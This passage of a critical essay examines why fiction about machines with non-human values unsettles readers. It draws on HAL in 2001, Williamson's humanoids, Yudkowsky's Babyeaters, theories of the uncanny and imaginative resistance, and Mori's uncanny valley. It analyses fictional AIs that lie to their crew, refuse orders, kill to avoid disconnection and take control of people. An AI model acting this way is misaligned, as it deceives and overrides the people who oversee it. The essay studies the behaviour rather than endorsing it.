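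In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in predicting, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that this skill can serve one final goal about as well as another. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, a name that suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible mind at almost every point. He allows some exceptions, for example because a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

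Yudkowsky supports the thesis with an example. If aliens offered to pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip it made, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine that simply wanted paperclips could do the same planning without the payment. Bostrom adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and knowing what is right always moves a mind a little. A stronger desire could still outweigh that motive, as happens to people every day.

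The thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that engineers are likely to build the strange ones, so showing that most real machines will be decent does not refute it.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a better objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. To outwit all of humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to think well about anything. The orthogonality thesis is convincing only for the narrower skill of finding means to ends, because a mind that can think about anything can also question its own goals, including whether paperclips are worth making.

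Defenders of the thesis can reply, as Bostrom did, that a machine offered a love of music would judge the offer by its only standard, the number of paperclips. That reply works for a mind with a single clear aim, but a jumble of wants like Agent-4's might well change on reflection. Kant's conclusion, though, requires Babyeaters, humans and Super Happy People to all change in the same direction, and a Babyeater who reflects on one of his values will judge it by the rest.

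A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* thought that enough impartiality could settle whether eating the children was wrong. He favoured ideal observer theory, which defines the right judgement as the one a fully informed and unbiased observer would make. Such an observer would know what it is like to be each of the children. The commenter expected the verdict to go against the Babyeaters, though he allowed that humans might be deceiving themselves just as badly. But he assumed that the observer would want the pain to stop, whereas the Babyeaters already feel intense sympathy for their children and believe that a good parent overcomes it.

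Yudkowsky's own position, which belongs to neither camp, appears in the story. After the meeting with the Super Happy People, Akon asks the Confessor in private whether humanity took a wrong turn. The Confessor says the aliens are no evidence that it did, because "They are not asking the same question we are." The Babyeaters work out what is most baby-eating and the Super Happy People what is most super happy. Neither is trying to find out what is *right*, even if the translation program uses that word. On this view, there can be a true answer about what is right, and a clever Babyeater could learn it without wanting to act on it.

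A Babyeater philosopher could likewise complain that humans have never once asked what is good. Yudkowsky would accept that. He thinks a person needs no ruling from outside humanity before rescuing a child. Akon replies that he studied the theory when he was young, but that it makes no difference when he is looking at the alien envoy and wondering why human doctors only partly numb the broken finger of a screaming ten-year-old.

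## How the telling produces unease

Readers who find "With Folded Hands" hard to bear are responding partly to how Williamson tells it, since a summary can sound like a comedy about robots that confiscate sewing needles. He controls the order in which readers learn the facts, shows events through one worried man, and has the machines always speak nicely. Other authors use the same methods to write about machines with very different values.

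### A mind the reader cannot enter

The critic Dorrit Cohn pointed out in 1978 that fiction is the only kind of narrative that can give the unspoken thoughts of someone other than the speaker. In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) builds on her work to study how authors write alien and artificial minds, and remarks that relatively few have tried. Most tell the story through a human character, who hears only what the machine chooses to say.

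We can usually get by without knowing a human stranger's reasons, because we guess at them from our own and are right often enough. Readers expect the same guesses to work on the machine, and for several pages they do. Then the machine does something nobody would have guessed, and readers learn that they may have misread it all along, even in scenes that seemed harmless.

Films often use faces to show what novels report as thoughts. A cut to an actor who has just heard bad news shows us how he took it. Kubrick cuts to HAL as well, but we see the same red lens every time. Faber (2013), in *From Star Trek to Siri*, takes up Mateas's (2006) point that these shots make viewers sense an inner life without letting them into it. Kubrick also shows us what HAL sees. When Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, we watch their lips move through the window from his point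 of view, but we still don't know what he will do.

Chion, in *The Voice in Cinema* (1999), gives a more general account of why a voice without a body is menacing. Audiences assume that a speaker they have never seen is everywhere, sees everything, knows everything and can do anything. A film can end this impression by showing the speaker, but HAL has no face to reveal. Chion's other examples include a criminal mastermind and the mother in *Psycho*, though, so a hidden speaker can frighten an audience without having strange values.

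### Good manners

Someone who apologizes before refusing a request usually thinks the other person's wishes matter. Readers know this from daily life, so they expect a polite speaker to give way when the matter is serious. They then learn that the machine is equally polite whether the subject is a late dinner or a death.

According to Michigan Public (2023), HAL's calm refusal shocked audiences in the 1960s, who were used to robots that were stronger than they were smart and generally followed orders. ACMI's *I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that* adds that Anthony Hopkins modeled Hannibal Lecter, the courteous cannibal in *The Silence of the Lambs*, on HAL. Since Lecter is human, courtesy alone can't make a character's ethics seem non-human. But it removes the signs of anger, so readers have to look for another reason for a killing.

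### Sensible premises

In Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), a robot named Cutie refuses to believe that the two engineers on his space station made him. He starts, as Descartes did, from the fact that he thinks and therefore exists. He then argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and that the engineers are soft, weak and unconscious for part of every day. He concludes that something greater must have made him, and decides it was the station's energy converter, which everyone aboard serves. The engineers assemble a robot in front of him to prove him wrong. He replies that they only put together parts that somebody else had made.

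Most readers accept Cutie's first step, don't question the second, and expect an obvious mistake before the end. The second step, that no being can create its superior, is weak because a dull couple can have a brilliant child, but Cutie doesn't doubt it and nobody can persuade him to. The story is funny because he runs the station perfectly, and the engineers decide that his religion does no harm. If Cutie's conclusion had required him to put them out of the airlock, Asimov could have written a horror story with almost the same argument.

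Readers are also partly responsible for the result when the machine starts from something they believe. If they first agreed that people should be safe, they helped make the case for taking away a boy's skates, and now they have to say where the reasoning should have stopped.

### One small thing after another

The ship's computer that counts bacteria would be little more than a joke if a story opened by explaining the computer's ethics. Suppose the writer instead begins a month before the fire. The engineer notices that the showers no longer run hot, and the computer says it would rather leave them as they are. Then the disinfectant disappears from the supply list. A crewman with an ear infection gets painkillers but no antibiotics, and the computer asks kindly after his ear every morning.

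The reader knows of some minor oddities and expects a fault, or perhaps a saboteur. When the storeroom door stays shut and the computer explains itself, the oddities all turn out to follow from one rule it has been applying for weeks. The ear is no different, but the reader now knows that the computer was never going to treat it and that all its kind enquiries were sincere. Williamson escalates in the same way, from bath taps to brain surgery.

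### No appeal

Readers of adventure stories expect a way out. In the original *Star Trek* series (1966–69), Captain Kirk repeatedly argues computers into destroying themselves. One of them, a space probe called Nomad, destroys whatever is imperfect and has spared Kirk only because it mistakes him for its creator. When Kirk tells Nomad that this error makes it imperfect too, it destroys itself. Nomad has killed billions, but the episode is reassuring because Kirk can stop it with an argument.

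In darker stories, people try everything that might move another person, such as orders, reasons, bargains and tears, and the reader keeps expecting the next attempt to succeed. A refusal is more unsettling when the machine has understood every word, because it has already taken the plea into account and the reader can no longer hope that somebody will make it understand. Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) creates this effect in about a page. Engineers link the computers of every inhabited planet and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one *now*. A man leaps to turn it off, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

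### The pod bay doors

All these methods come together in a short scene in *2001*. HAL has killed Poole outside the ship, and Bowman has taken a pod to bring back the body. While he is away, HAL shuts off life support to the three sleeping crew members. Bowman comes back and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors. Unlike the audience, he doesn't know that the sleepers are dead or that HAL has read his lips.

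HAL doesn't answer at first, and Bowman repeats his call with growing urgency. The silence lasts 43 seconds, according to a column on the scene in The A.V. Club. Then HAL says that he is sorry and that he can't do it. A polite official who says "can't" usually means that a rule or a breakdown prevents him from helping. Bowman reacts as if something had broken and asks what the problem is. HAL says that Bowman knows the problem as well as he does.

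The University of Illinois' transcript, *hal dialog*, gives HAL and Bowman only seven speeches each in the pod bay door scene of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to put at risk, that he knows about the plan to disconnect him, and how he found out. He never mentions that the hibernating crew are dead or that he killed Poole. He also doesn't explain why the mission matters so much, or tell Bowman outright that he is leaving him to die. When Bowman says he will use the emergency airlock, HAL replies that he will find that "rather difficult" without a helmet. Many viewers realize only then that Bowman left his helmet behind.

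Bowman lies in this exchange, twice denying that he knows what HAL means. Apart from "can't", everything HAL says in it appears to be true. But HAL lied a few minutes earlier, when Bowman asked what had happened to Poole. He used the same apology then, saying he was sorry but didn't have enough information.

Each of HAL's polite phrases is part of his refusal, so the politeness doesn't soften it. He apologizes as if the question were settled. By saying "I'm afraid," he presents his own decision as a regrettable fact about the world. His compliment on Bowman's precautions against being overheard also reveals that they failed. When Bowman orders him once more to open the doors, HAL says the conversation no longer serves any purpose and ends it with a goodbye.

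HAL's premise is respectable too. Bowman has given years of his life to the mission and would agree that nobody should jeopardize it. But HAL also assumes that the mission needs HAL and not the crew. Bowman would reject that assumption, but HAL never states it, so he has no chance to dispute it.

The A.V. Club's columnist finds HAL's long silence the most human moment in the scene, like that of someone who can't face a conversation and gives in only because the caller won't stop. That is plausible, since HAL can obviously hear. But he might instead have thought answering was pointless, as he does at the end. We can't tell which from his tone, because he sounds exactly as he did when making small talk.

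Bowman blasts himself through the vacuum into the airlock and begins to remove HAL's memory. Now HAL pleads, and Bowman hardly answers. HAL says "I'm afraid" again, but this time he means it literally, and he says he can feel his mind going. His voice is still gentle and level. Many viewers pity him, even though he has just killed four people, because he has finally told them how something feels to him.

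### Stories told from the inside

That pity suggests a test. If a closed mind makes a machine unsettling, opening it should make the feeling go away.

Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first of her Murderbot Diaries, could have been a horror story. A heavily armed security robot, made partly of cloned human tissue, hides its face behind an opaque visor. It has secretly broken the device that forces it to obey, and it privately calls itself Murderbot. The scientists it guards are alarmed when they find out. But the robot is the narrator, so readers have known about the broken device since the first page. They also know that it has used its freedom to watch some 35,000 hours of entertainment and hates being looked at. In an interview quoted by Matthews, Wells says she was tired of AIs that long to be human or want revenge, and wrote one that "just wanted to be left alone".

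Readers tend to love Murderbot, but that may be because Wells lets them see its thoughts or because she makes it a shy and rather decent person who risks its life for its clients and resents its employer. The scientists' alarm is better evidence that not knowing a machine's thoughts causes unease, because Murderbot's values are close to theirs and they are still frightened for as long as they can't tell what it is thinking.

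A starship's computer narrates most of Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015). When the colonists begin killing one another, it takes control of them. Readers have followed the computer through the years in which an engineer, Devi, taught it to make decisions, so they see a conscientious mind reluctantly making one. Told from outside, the same events might look like the start of another Colossus. Again the values are familiar, since most people would want somebody to stop the killing.

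The narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) used to be a warship with thousands of human bodies, taken from prisoners whose minds it had replaced with its own. Leckie has said that the thought of depicting this kept her from starting for a long time. If she described everything the ship sensed, readers couldn't follow the story, but if she kept to one body, it would seem more separate from the ship than it was. She settled on an "I" that can be in several places at once and can read its officers' emotions. Matthews observes that Leckie's ships have emotions too, partly to help them decide what to attend to. The narrator loves singing and loved a lieutenant it was forced to shoot, and most readers want it to have its revenge.

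Yet when the ship takes over a newly thawed prisoner's body, the same narrator describes her terror as if it were routine maintenance. Readers are as far inside the ship's mind as they can get, and its calm appals them. This isn't quite a non-human ethics, though, because the human citizens of Leckie's empire accept the practice, and real slave-owners have been just as calm.

A cleaner example is Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Ruin* (2019), parts of which are narrated by an alien parasite inside a human explorer. The parasite calls itself "we", has no ill will toward its host, and marvels at the strange and elaborate place it has found. Matthews comments on its strong urge to explore. Readers know exactly what it wants, which makes these passages more unsettling because the place it is happily exploring is a living person.

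HAL is nearly the same machine in Clarke's novel and Kubrick's film, but only the novel explains what is happening in its mind. The narrator says that HAL was making mistakes like a neurotic who "could not observe his own symptoms" (reprinted in The MIT Press Reader). The A.V. Club's columnist thinks Clarke was wrong to explain so much. The novel's HAL is easier to pity, but the comparison is imperfect because the novel lacks the film's conversation at the pod bay doors.

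Showing readers a machine's thoughts removes the unease of not knowing what it will do or why, but not the unease caused by its values. Authors who win sympathy for a machine have nearly always given it values that readers share.

### Vinge's problem

All these narrators think in ways a human novelist can portray. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, ran into difficulty early on when he tried to portray a much greater intelligence. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. The important sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Vinge law*, Vinge recalls that Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story," and added that nobody else could either.

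An author who wants to write down a superior mind's brilliant idea must have the idea first. If she can, the character is no cleverer than she is, at least on that point; otherwise she has to give the character a worse idea and call it brilliant. Mystery writers get round a mild form of this problem because they know who the murderer is before they start and can spend months on what a detective works out in a minute. But the detective is still only a faster and better-informed version of the author.

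Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. But a rocket has no thoughts to imagine, so a writer could describe one by knowing roughly what it would do. The blog also points out that people can study how a dog experiences the world without being able to imagine being a dog. That is true, but a dog isn't cleverer than the person studying it. The objection therefore works well for describing what a superintelligence does, but much less well for describing what it thinks.

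Vinge's problem concerns intelligence rather than values, so a writer can give a machine a non-human ethics without facing it. For example, nothing HAL says to Bowman is beyond a bright human. The problem becomes serious when a machine has to outwit everybody, or when the author wants us to believe that the machine reached its morality through an insight we lack.

Vinge advised keeping such characters offstage, or writing about them as children or in disguise. He also thought of making them senile. Most authors who leave the character's abilities intact use one of a few methods, each with a drawback.

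In *Solaris* (1961), Stanisław Lem never explains why a planet's ocean, which seems to be alive, sends each researcher a living copy of someone from his past. It could be a gift, an experiment or a reflex. Matthews calls such minds "numinous", beyond rational understanding, and thinks they can be more powerful than anything an author spells out. But nobody can argue with the ocean, and readers never learn whether it has any morality at all, so they may fear it only as a natural danger, like deep water.

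Some stories translate only some of a non-human character's reasons into human terms. In China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station* (2000), a huge spider called the Weaver talks in a torrent of half-sense about threads and colours, and acts to make the pattern of the world more beautiful. Readers understand just enough to see that it has a standard and cares about it. In Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, AIs attach a complex number to each word for a feeling, so that Love (5+7i) differs from Love (5−7i). The two numbers differ only in the sign of the imaginary part, and people have no word for that difference.

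As with Sable, translation risks adding human feelings. Tchaikovsky, who has also written from the point of view of spiders and octopuses, told an interviewer that he feels an almost "gravitational pull" towards making such characters more human. If he resists it too much, readers can't follow. Matthews concludes that even writers who most want strangeness have to give readers something familiar.

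The third way is to show only effects. An author doesn't need to know the moves to write that a chess champion won in twenty, and Banks can have the Minds bring down an empire without giving their calculations. This suits a frightening story well, since the characters usually see only the effects too. But readers can't check the plan, so a careless author can pass off any coincidence as genius. Readers also don't learn the machine's reasons, so they can't tell whether it has a strange morality or none.

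Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) is told from inside a superhuman mind. Its narrator is Leon, a man whose intelligence increases greatly after a hormone treatment for brain damage. He designs a new language because no existing one can express his thoughts, but Chiang has to tell us this in English. Leon cares about the beauty of the patterns he sees and very little about other people. In the end he fights an equally intelligent rival, who destroys his mind by saying the word "understand", which has no such effect on the reader.

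## What philosophers and critics say the unease is

Readers relax once they know what Murderbot is thinking, but knowing what Tchaikovsky's parasite thinks makes them more uneasy. Philosophers and critics were explaining feelings like these long before either book. Some trace the unease to not knowing what one is dealing with. Others think we are disturbed by something we recognize from our own childhood or from the way we live now.

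### Doubt about what is there

In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny* (1906), the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch starts from the word *unheimlich*, "uncanny", which suggests that somebody doesn't feel at home. He thinks people want to master their surroundings intellectually and feel exposed when they can't, and that doubt about whether a thing is alive unsettles them most reliably. In his example, a traveller in an ancient forest sits down on a tree trunk, and it begins to move. The traveller is terrified while he can't tell what is moving. When he sees that it is a giant snake, he fears for his safety instead, which Jentsch counts as a different feeling. Psychologists now make a similar distinction between eeriness, the feeling of being unnerved, and perceived threat, the judgement that something may cause harm.

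According to Jentsch, a storyteller can unsettle readers by leaving them unsure whether a character is a person or an automaton, as long as they don't think about the question directly and settle it. He also noticed that lifelike automata are more unsettling than crude ones, decades before Mori proposed the uncanny valley.

If he is right, Ava should unsettle viewers, and she does. HAL partly fits his account too. Early in *2001*, a television interviewer asks Bowman whether HAL has real feelings, and Bowman replies that nobody can truthfully answer. But Underhill sells androids for a living and never mistakes the humanoids for people. The story becomes harder to bear when Sledge tells him who made them and why. Nobody doubts that the Babyeaters are alive, either.

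Two of Jentsch's minor remarks fit these characters better. He says people are wary of anyone who thinks, feels and acts differently from the majority. He also says that an epileptic fit frightens onlookers because they see mechanical processes in what they had taken for a unified mind. Viewers may feel something similar when they notice that HAL's tone stays the same no matter what he is apologizing for.

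The British critic Mark Fisher shifted the doubt from whether a thing is alive to whether there is an intention behind it. In *The Weird and the Eerie* (2016), he calls a place or thing eerie when something is present where there should be nothing, or nothing is present where there should be something. A bird's cry is eerie if there seems to be a purpose behind it. Stonehenge is eerie because we know that somebody built it but not why. In each case we are asking whether anyone is acting, and what kind of being it could be. A mystery is eerie only if it also hints at a mind outside common experience.

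This description fits the ship's computer very well during the weeks when the showers run cold and the disinfectant disappears. It also fits HAL's 43 seconds of silence and Lem's ocean in *Solaris*, which never explains itself. One of Fisher's own examples is Daphne du Maurier's story "The Birds" (1952), in which flocks of birds attack people. The characters blame the weather and then the Russians. At last the BBC stops broadcasting, and they lose any hope of an explanation as well as their safety.

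Fisher says the eerie vanishes as soon as somebody answers the questions. The engineer should therefore feel better when the computer tells her about the bacteria, but she plainly doesn't. His other term, the weird, is more useful here. A weird thing seems not to belong in the world, but since it exists, our ideas about the world must be inadequate. He thinks a black hole is weirder than a vampire, because vampires follow familiar rules, while a black hole is part of nature and shows that nature is stranger than we supposed. When the computer explains itself, it stops being eerie and becomes weird. The engineer now knows exactly what it wants, but such a wish doesn't fit her idea of a conscientious mind.

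But this describes the feeling more than it explains it. Fisher insists that the weird fascinates people and need not frighten them, so something else must make this discovery unpleasant.

### Something familiar that comes back

Freud (1919), in *The ‘Uncanny’*, agreed with Jentsch that the feeling exists but thought Jentsch had missed its source. For Freud, the uncanny is something once familiar that the mind has repressed and that now returns. He found a clue in the dictionary entries for *heimlich*, the opposite of *unheimlich* ("uncanny"). *Heimlich* means "homely", but it also means "secret", and in some uses it means the same as *unheimlich*.

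Freud's main evidence is E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sand-Man" (1816), about a student, Nathaniel, who falls in love with a clockwork doll. As a child Nathaniel dreaded the Sand-Man, who tears out children's eyes, and he comes to believe that an optician is the Sand-Man. Freud argues that doubt can't be the cause of the uncanny effect, because by the end readers know Nathaniel is right and the story is just as uncanny. He attributes the effect to the fear of losing one's eyes, which he takes to be a disguised fear of castration. Spassova (2022), in *Freud and Jentsch Read Hoffmann's Uncanny Automata*, connects Jentsch's theory with a different Hoffmann story, "Automata", so the two men may have relied on different stories that each fit their own theory.

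Fisher compares the castration theory to a mediocre detective's solution to a mystery, and it explains little about HAL. But the broader idea fits "With Folded Hands" well. Williamson traced the story's feeling to his mother and the crib. When a humanoid offers Underhill plastic blocks, it treats him much as most adult readers were treated in childhood by somebody who loved them, took away the scissors and would not listen to reason.

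Freud also argued that ghosts aren't uncanny in *Hamlet* because readers adjust to a world that has ghosts in it, and that nothing is uncanny in a fairy tale for the same reason. The feeling returns when a writer pretends to describe ordinary life, or hides the rules of the invented world for as long as possible. This may be why a humanoid on a vacant lot in Two Rivers is more disturbing than a talking drone in one of Banks's novels.

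*Three Worlds Collide* is a harder case, because its world is openly invented and the Super Happy People still disturb many readers. Freud's theory allows for this, since it holds that repressed childhood fears keep their power in any setting. An analyst could easily find such a fear in a story about parents who eat their children. But an analyst could find one in almost any story, so it is hard to imagine a story that would prove the theory wrong.

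### Things that fit no category

In *The Nature of Horror* (1987), the philosopher Noël Carroll bases his account of horror on how characters react to monsters, as when Jonathan Harker shudders and feels sick at Dracula's touch. He concludes that horror requires judging a monster to be both threatening and impure, since threat alone would cause fear and impurity alone would cause disgust.

Carroll takes his account of impurity from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that people find something unclean when it falls between their culture's categories. On her reading of Leviticus, lobsters are an abomination because they crawl, as land animals should, but live in the sea. In Carroll's account, werewolves mix species, zombies are both living and dead, and robots mix the living and the lifeless. He says that such monsters are "cognitively threatening" as well as dangerous, because they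 don't fit what people think they know.

However, few of the machines in these stories are disgusting. HAL's red lens isn't repulsive, and Aurora lets a humanoid do her hair. By Carroll's definition, these machines should cause only fear, but that description leaves out most of what is peculiar about them.

One could save Carroll's theory by extending it to moral categories. A humanoid is both a nurse and a jailer, and a Babyeater is both a devoted parent and a killer of children. Readers know how to respond to each role separately, but neither response fits the combination. This seems to explain the confusion, but it leaves out the disgust that made the theory one of horror. Carroll remarks in a footnote that logical paradoxes may horrify philosophers, but that people do not normally regard them as impure.

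Sledge's operation poses a different problem for Carroll's theory of horror. Bátori, in *Genre Identification and the Case of Horror*, objects that events can be as threatening and impure as monsters, and what the humanoids do to Sledge is certainly more horrible than the humanoids themselves. *Still Two Problematic Theses in Carroll's Account of Horror* disputes Carroll's further claim that audiences take their feelings from the characters. Sledge wakes up pink and cheerful, and his cheerfulness horrifies readers. Carroll could answer that readers are taking their feelings from Underhill, who is shaking in the car. But the ending would surely have been more horrifying if the humanoids had operated on Underhill too, even though nobody in it would have been unhappy.

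IAI News' *The Philosophy of Horror*, a later restatement of the theory, defines a monster as a being whose existence science denies. Hannibal Lecter qualifies because no real murderer is so nearly omniscient. HAL qualified easily in 1968. A computer that talks, plays chess and refuses requests is now scientifically possible, but the scene at the pod bay doors is still unsettling.

### Our own rules seen from outside

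The critic Darko Suvin (1979), in *Estrangement and Cognition*, defines science fiction as "the literature of cognitive estrangement", though he wasn't trying to explain fear. Canavan (2016), in *The “Suvin Event”*, says that even Suvin's detractors have spent four decades reacting to him. Estrangement, an idea Suvin took from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, means showing people something they recognize in a way that makes it look unfamiliar. Brecht's model was Galileo, who watched a swinging chandelier as if he had never expected it to swing, and so discovered the rule it followed. "Cognitive" means that the strange world must also obey rules that a reader can work out, so a flying carpet, which ignores gravity, doesn't qualify.

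A story of this kind shows readers another set of norms, and their own begin to look like one option among several. The Super Happy envoy does this when she asks why humans let a child's broken finger hurt, which readers had never thought of as a choice. The humanoids' confiscations have the same effect on parents who have taken things away from their own children. On this account, a machine's ethics should disturb people most when it takes something they already do further.

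The paperclip maximiser fits Suvin's account poorly because it doesn't make readers doubt their own values. Estrangement can also be a pleasure, as it was for Galileo, and Murderbot's bafflement at human habits makes readers laugh. So Suvin's account can explain what many readers are thinking when they put the story down, but not why the thought is unwelcome. The most likely reason is that they can't justify the old norm and don't want to give it up.

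### What readers will not grant

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume observed that we easily forgive a poet's mistaken beliefs about nature or the gods. But when a poet describes vicious conduct without disapproving of it, we cannot share his feelings, and Hume thought we shouldn't try. This is an exception to Freud's later claim that readers accept a writer's ruling about the invented world "in every case".

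Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance. In Kendall Walton's standard example, from 1994, a story says that Giselda killed her baby, and that she did the right thing because it was a girl. Readers accept the killing and the baby's sex because the author says so, but they don't accept that she did the right thing. They decide that the narrator or the author believes it.

The puzzle is whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine that an immoral act is right. In "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000), Tamar Gendler argued that they are unwilling. To show that readers can imagine impossible things, she wrote a fable in which twelve stops being the sum of two prime numbers. When a story says that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl, Gendler argued, readers resist because they suspect the author wants them to accept that view in real life.

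An example from Stephen Yablo counts against this as the whole explanation. In his story, children hunting for an oval pick up a five-fingered maple leaf, and the narrator says that they have found one. Readers refuse to accept this too, though nobody suspects Yablo of trying to change their beliefs about ovals. In "Morality, Fiction, and Possibility" (2004), Brian Weatherson explained the refusal by arguing that some facts hold because of other facts. Once an author has given the leaf five fingers, its shape is settled, and he can't separately declare it oval. In the same way, once Giselda has killed a healthy baby for being a girl, the author can't separately decide whether it was wrong. Gendler later allowed that the usual examples involve both inability and unwillingness to imagine what the story claims.

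Kathleen Stock suggested in 2005 that the examples fail because they are so short, and that a reader who knew enough about Giselda's world might understand the claim. Yudkowsky's novella is a good test of this. He supplies the Babyeaters' evolution, farming, vocabulary and poetry. By the end, this context has helped most readers understand why a Babyeater thinks that eating children is good, but it has brought them no closer to agreeing.

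Hardly any readers resist the statement that the Babyeaters believe eating babies is right, and both theories explain why. Readers can accept it without adopting a moral view outside the story, so the suspicion Gendler describes doesn't arise. On Weatherson's account, the author is free to invent what a character believes, because that is a separate fact from whether the belief is true. People routinely make the same distinction when they accept that a historical figure sincerely approved of slavery.

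Readers accept that the machine believes its act is right, but not that the act is right. This gap probably contributes to their discomfort, but it can't explain it alone. Readers are not troubled by a character who believes he is Napoleon, and Cutie's religion, which is just as false, is funny. In those cases they can say which fact the character has wrong. The humanoids have made no such mistake about Sledge. They know what his memories meant to him, how he felt about losing them and how he feels now. If Weatherson is right, those facts are enough to make the operation wrong. The reader is as sure that it is wrong as of anything in the story, but has no way to correct the humanoids, because they know all the same facts and are not moved.

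Some readers came to prefer the Super Happy People's offer, so for them the gap closed. Readers who are only half persuaded might be the most uncomfortable, because they have begun to doubt a refusal that once felt certain.

### The machine as a stand-in for people

Many critics would say that all this takes the machine too literally. Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and his robots are an exploited workforce. Asimov's Georges redefine "human being" to suit themselves, as slave-owners did. Ava is a woman whom a rich man built to his own taste and locked up. In his essay "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear" (2017), Ted Chiang argued that a machine that covers the Earth in strawberry fields is behaving as every technology start-up wishes it could. On this view, executives who fear such a machine have described their own companies. Fisher called capital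 eerie because it has no substance yet has more influence than things that do. Suvin regretted in a 2014 postscript that his essay contained "far too little Marx", and said that critics should judge what is new in a story from the standpoint of exploited people.

Monster theory is the most general version of this view. The medievalist Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set it out in seven theses in 1996, and Tlili (2025) applies it to AI in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the theory, a monster expresses the fears and wishes of the culture that made it, so AI stands for the fear of losing jobs and privacy and the hope of better medicine. Monsters also upset categories, as a program that paints pictures does by making it unclear who counts as an artist. Tlili also argues that fear of the monster is really fear of the self. The best example is a biased algorithm,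 which alarms people partly because it learned its prejudices from records of their own actions.

This approach explains why the machines change with the times, which the other theories mostly ignore. AM and Colossus are Cold War military computers, the humanoids of 1947 are offered on a free home trial, and Samantha runs on a phone. The approach also explains why so many readers take the machine's side.

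Replacing the machine with a human being shows how much a story depends on the machine. If Radius were a human slave, *R.U.R.* would lose very little. An overprotective mother or a well-meaning colonial governor could do much of what the humanoids do, but neither could make Underhill grateful by operating on his brain.

The ship's computer, by contrast, can't be standing in for a group of people, because no group holds its view. The closest are perhaps the Jain monks who sweep the ground in front of them to avoid crushing small creatures. But Jain teaching ranks living things by how many senses they have, which puts the engineer far above the bacteria. A critic could call the story a satire on environmentalists, which might explain why it is funny, but not why the engineer can't find anything to say.

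Tlili discusses the boundary between human and non-human intelligence mostly in terms of its effect on people, connecting it with their loneliness and with the fear that AI will replace real human contact. A machine could raise both worries without having any values of its own. If fear of the monster is always fear of the self, a mind with truly foreign values is impossible by definition, and no story could be evidence that a writer had imagined one.

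### Whether everyone feels it

Jentsch and Freud, who began this debate, did not think the feeling was universal. Jentsch declined to define the uncanny because the same thing doesn't affect everybody, and he noted that experts often feel nothing. Freud admitted that nothing had struck him as uncanny for a long time.

Later philosophers and critics disagree about how much the unease should vary between cultures. If monsters are whatever falls between a culture's categories, as Carroll says, cultures that draw the line between living and lifeless things differently should find different machines monstrous. The unease should vary much less if it comes from childhood helplessness, since every child is helpless.

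*Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (Huang, 2024) compares Chinese and English-language science fiction. Asimov's robots grow more human as they develop, while the AIs in Hao Jingfang's collection *Humanity's Other Shore* (2017) have no emotions and keep to values and aims that aren't human. Machines with non-human values therefore aren't unique to Western writers.

The several decades between Asimov and Hao could account for as much of the difference between them as language does, so it would be rash to read the contrast as one between two nations. Asimov was arguing against the "Frankenstein complex" of the pulp magazines. Hao was writing when AI was advancing quickly, and Huang thinks Hao made her machines emotionless to reassert what is irreplaceable in people.

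The methods are much the same. Liu Cixin, in his trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, and Arthur C. Clarke both keep their aliens alien by hiding the aliens' point of view and saying little about them as individuals. Han Song's *Subway* (2011) and Jeff VanderMeer's *Annihilation* (2014) both use uncanny effects and contain beings that stay unknowable. Their social targets differ, though. Han uses a train lost in underground tunnels to mock the official story of China's unending progress, while VanderMeer had the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in mind. Huang concludes that the nonhuman character is both a mirror of people and their opposite, which allows the social readings but also allows others.

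Writers in both languages hide the same things, which suggests that they expect readers to respond in similar ways, but doesn't show that readers do. Huang also warns against the label "Chinese-style science fiction" because it turns a varied literature into an exotic opposite of the Western kind. Chinese science fiction includes both Liu's aliens, who embody a universe without morality, and Hao's AIs, which have values of their own.

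## What experiments have found about unease at machine minds

Psychologists can test whether machine minds make people uneasy, and which features cause the unease. Participants have mostly looked at robots or read a paragraph about one, so the results apply to fiction only indirectly, though they may be more relevant to it than the psychologists intended.

### Mori's valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, who taught robotics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published an essay in an obscure Japanese journal about machines that look human. The authorised English translation is *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). Mori imagined a graph of how much people like a robot against how human it looks. An industrial robot arm looks nothing like a person, and people feel little about it. A toy robot with a face and two legs is more appealing. Liking keeps rising until the robot looks almost human, then drops sharply,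 forming the valley of the title, and recovers only for something that passes as a healthy person.

Mori's best example is an artificial hand. Some models had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and fingerprints, and at a glance people took them for real. But someone who shook one would find it cold and limp. Mori thought movement made the rise and the fall steeper, so he put a corpse in the valley and a walking corpse at the bottom. He advised designers to stop short of the valley, and suggested that a handsome wooden hand, like those on statues of the Buddha, might be better than a nearly perfect copy.

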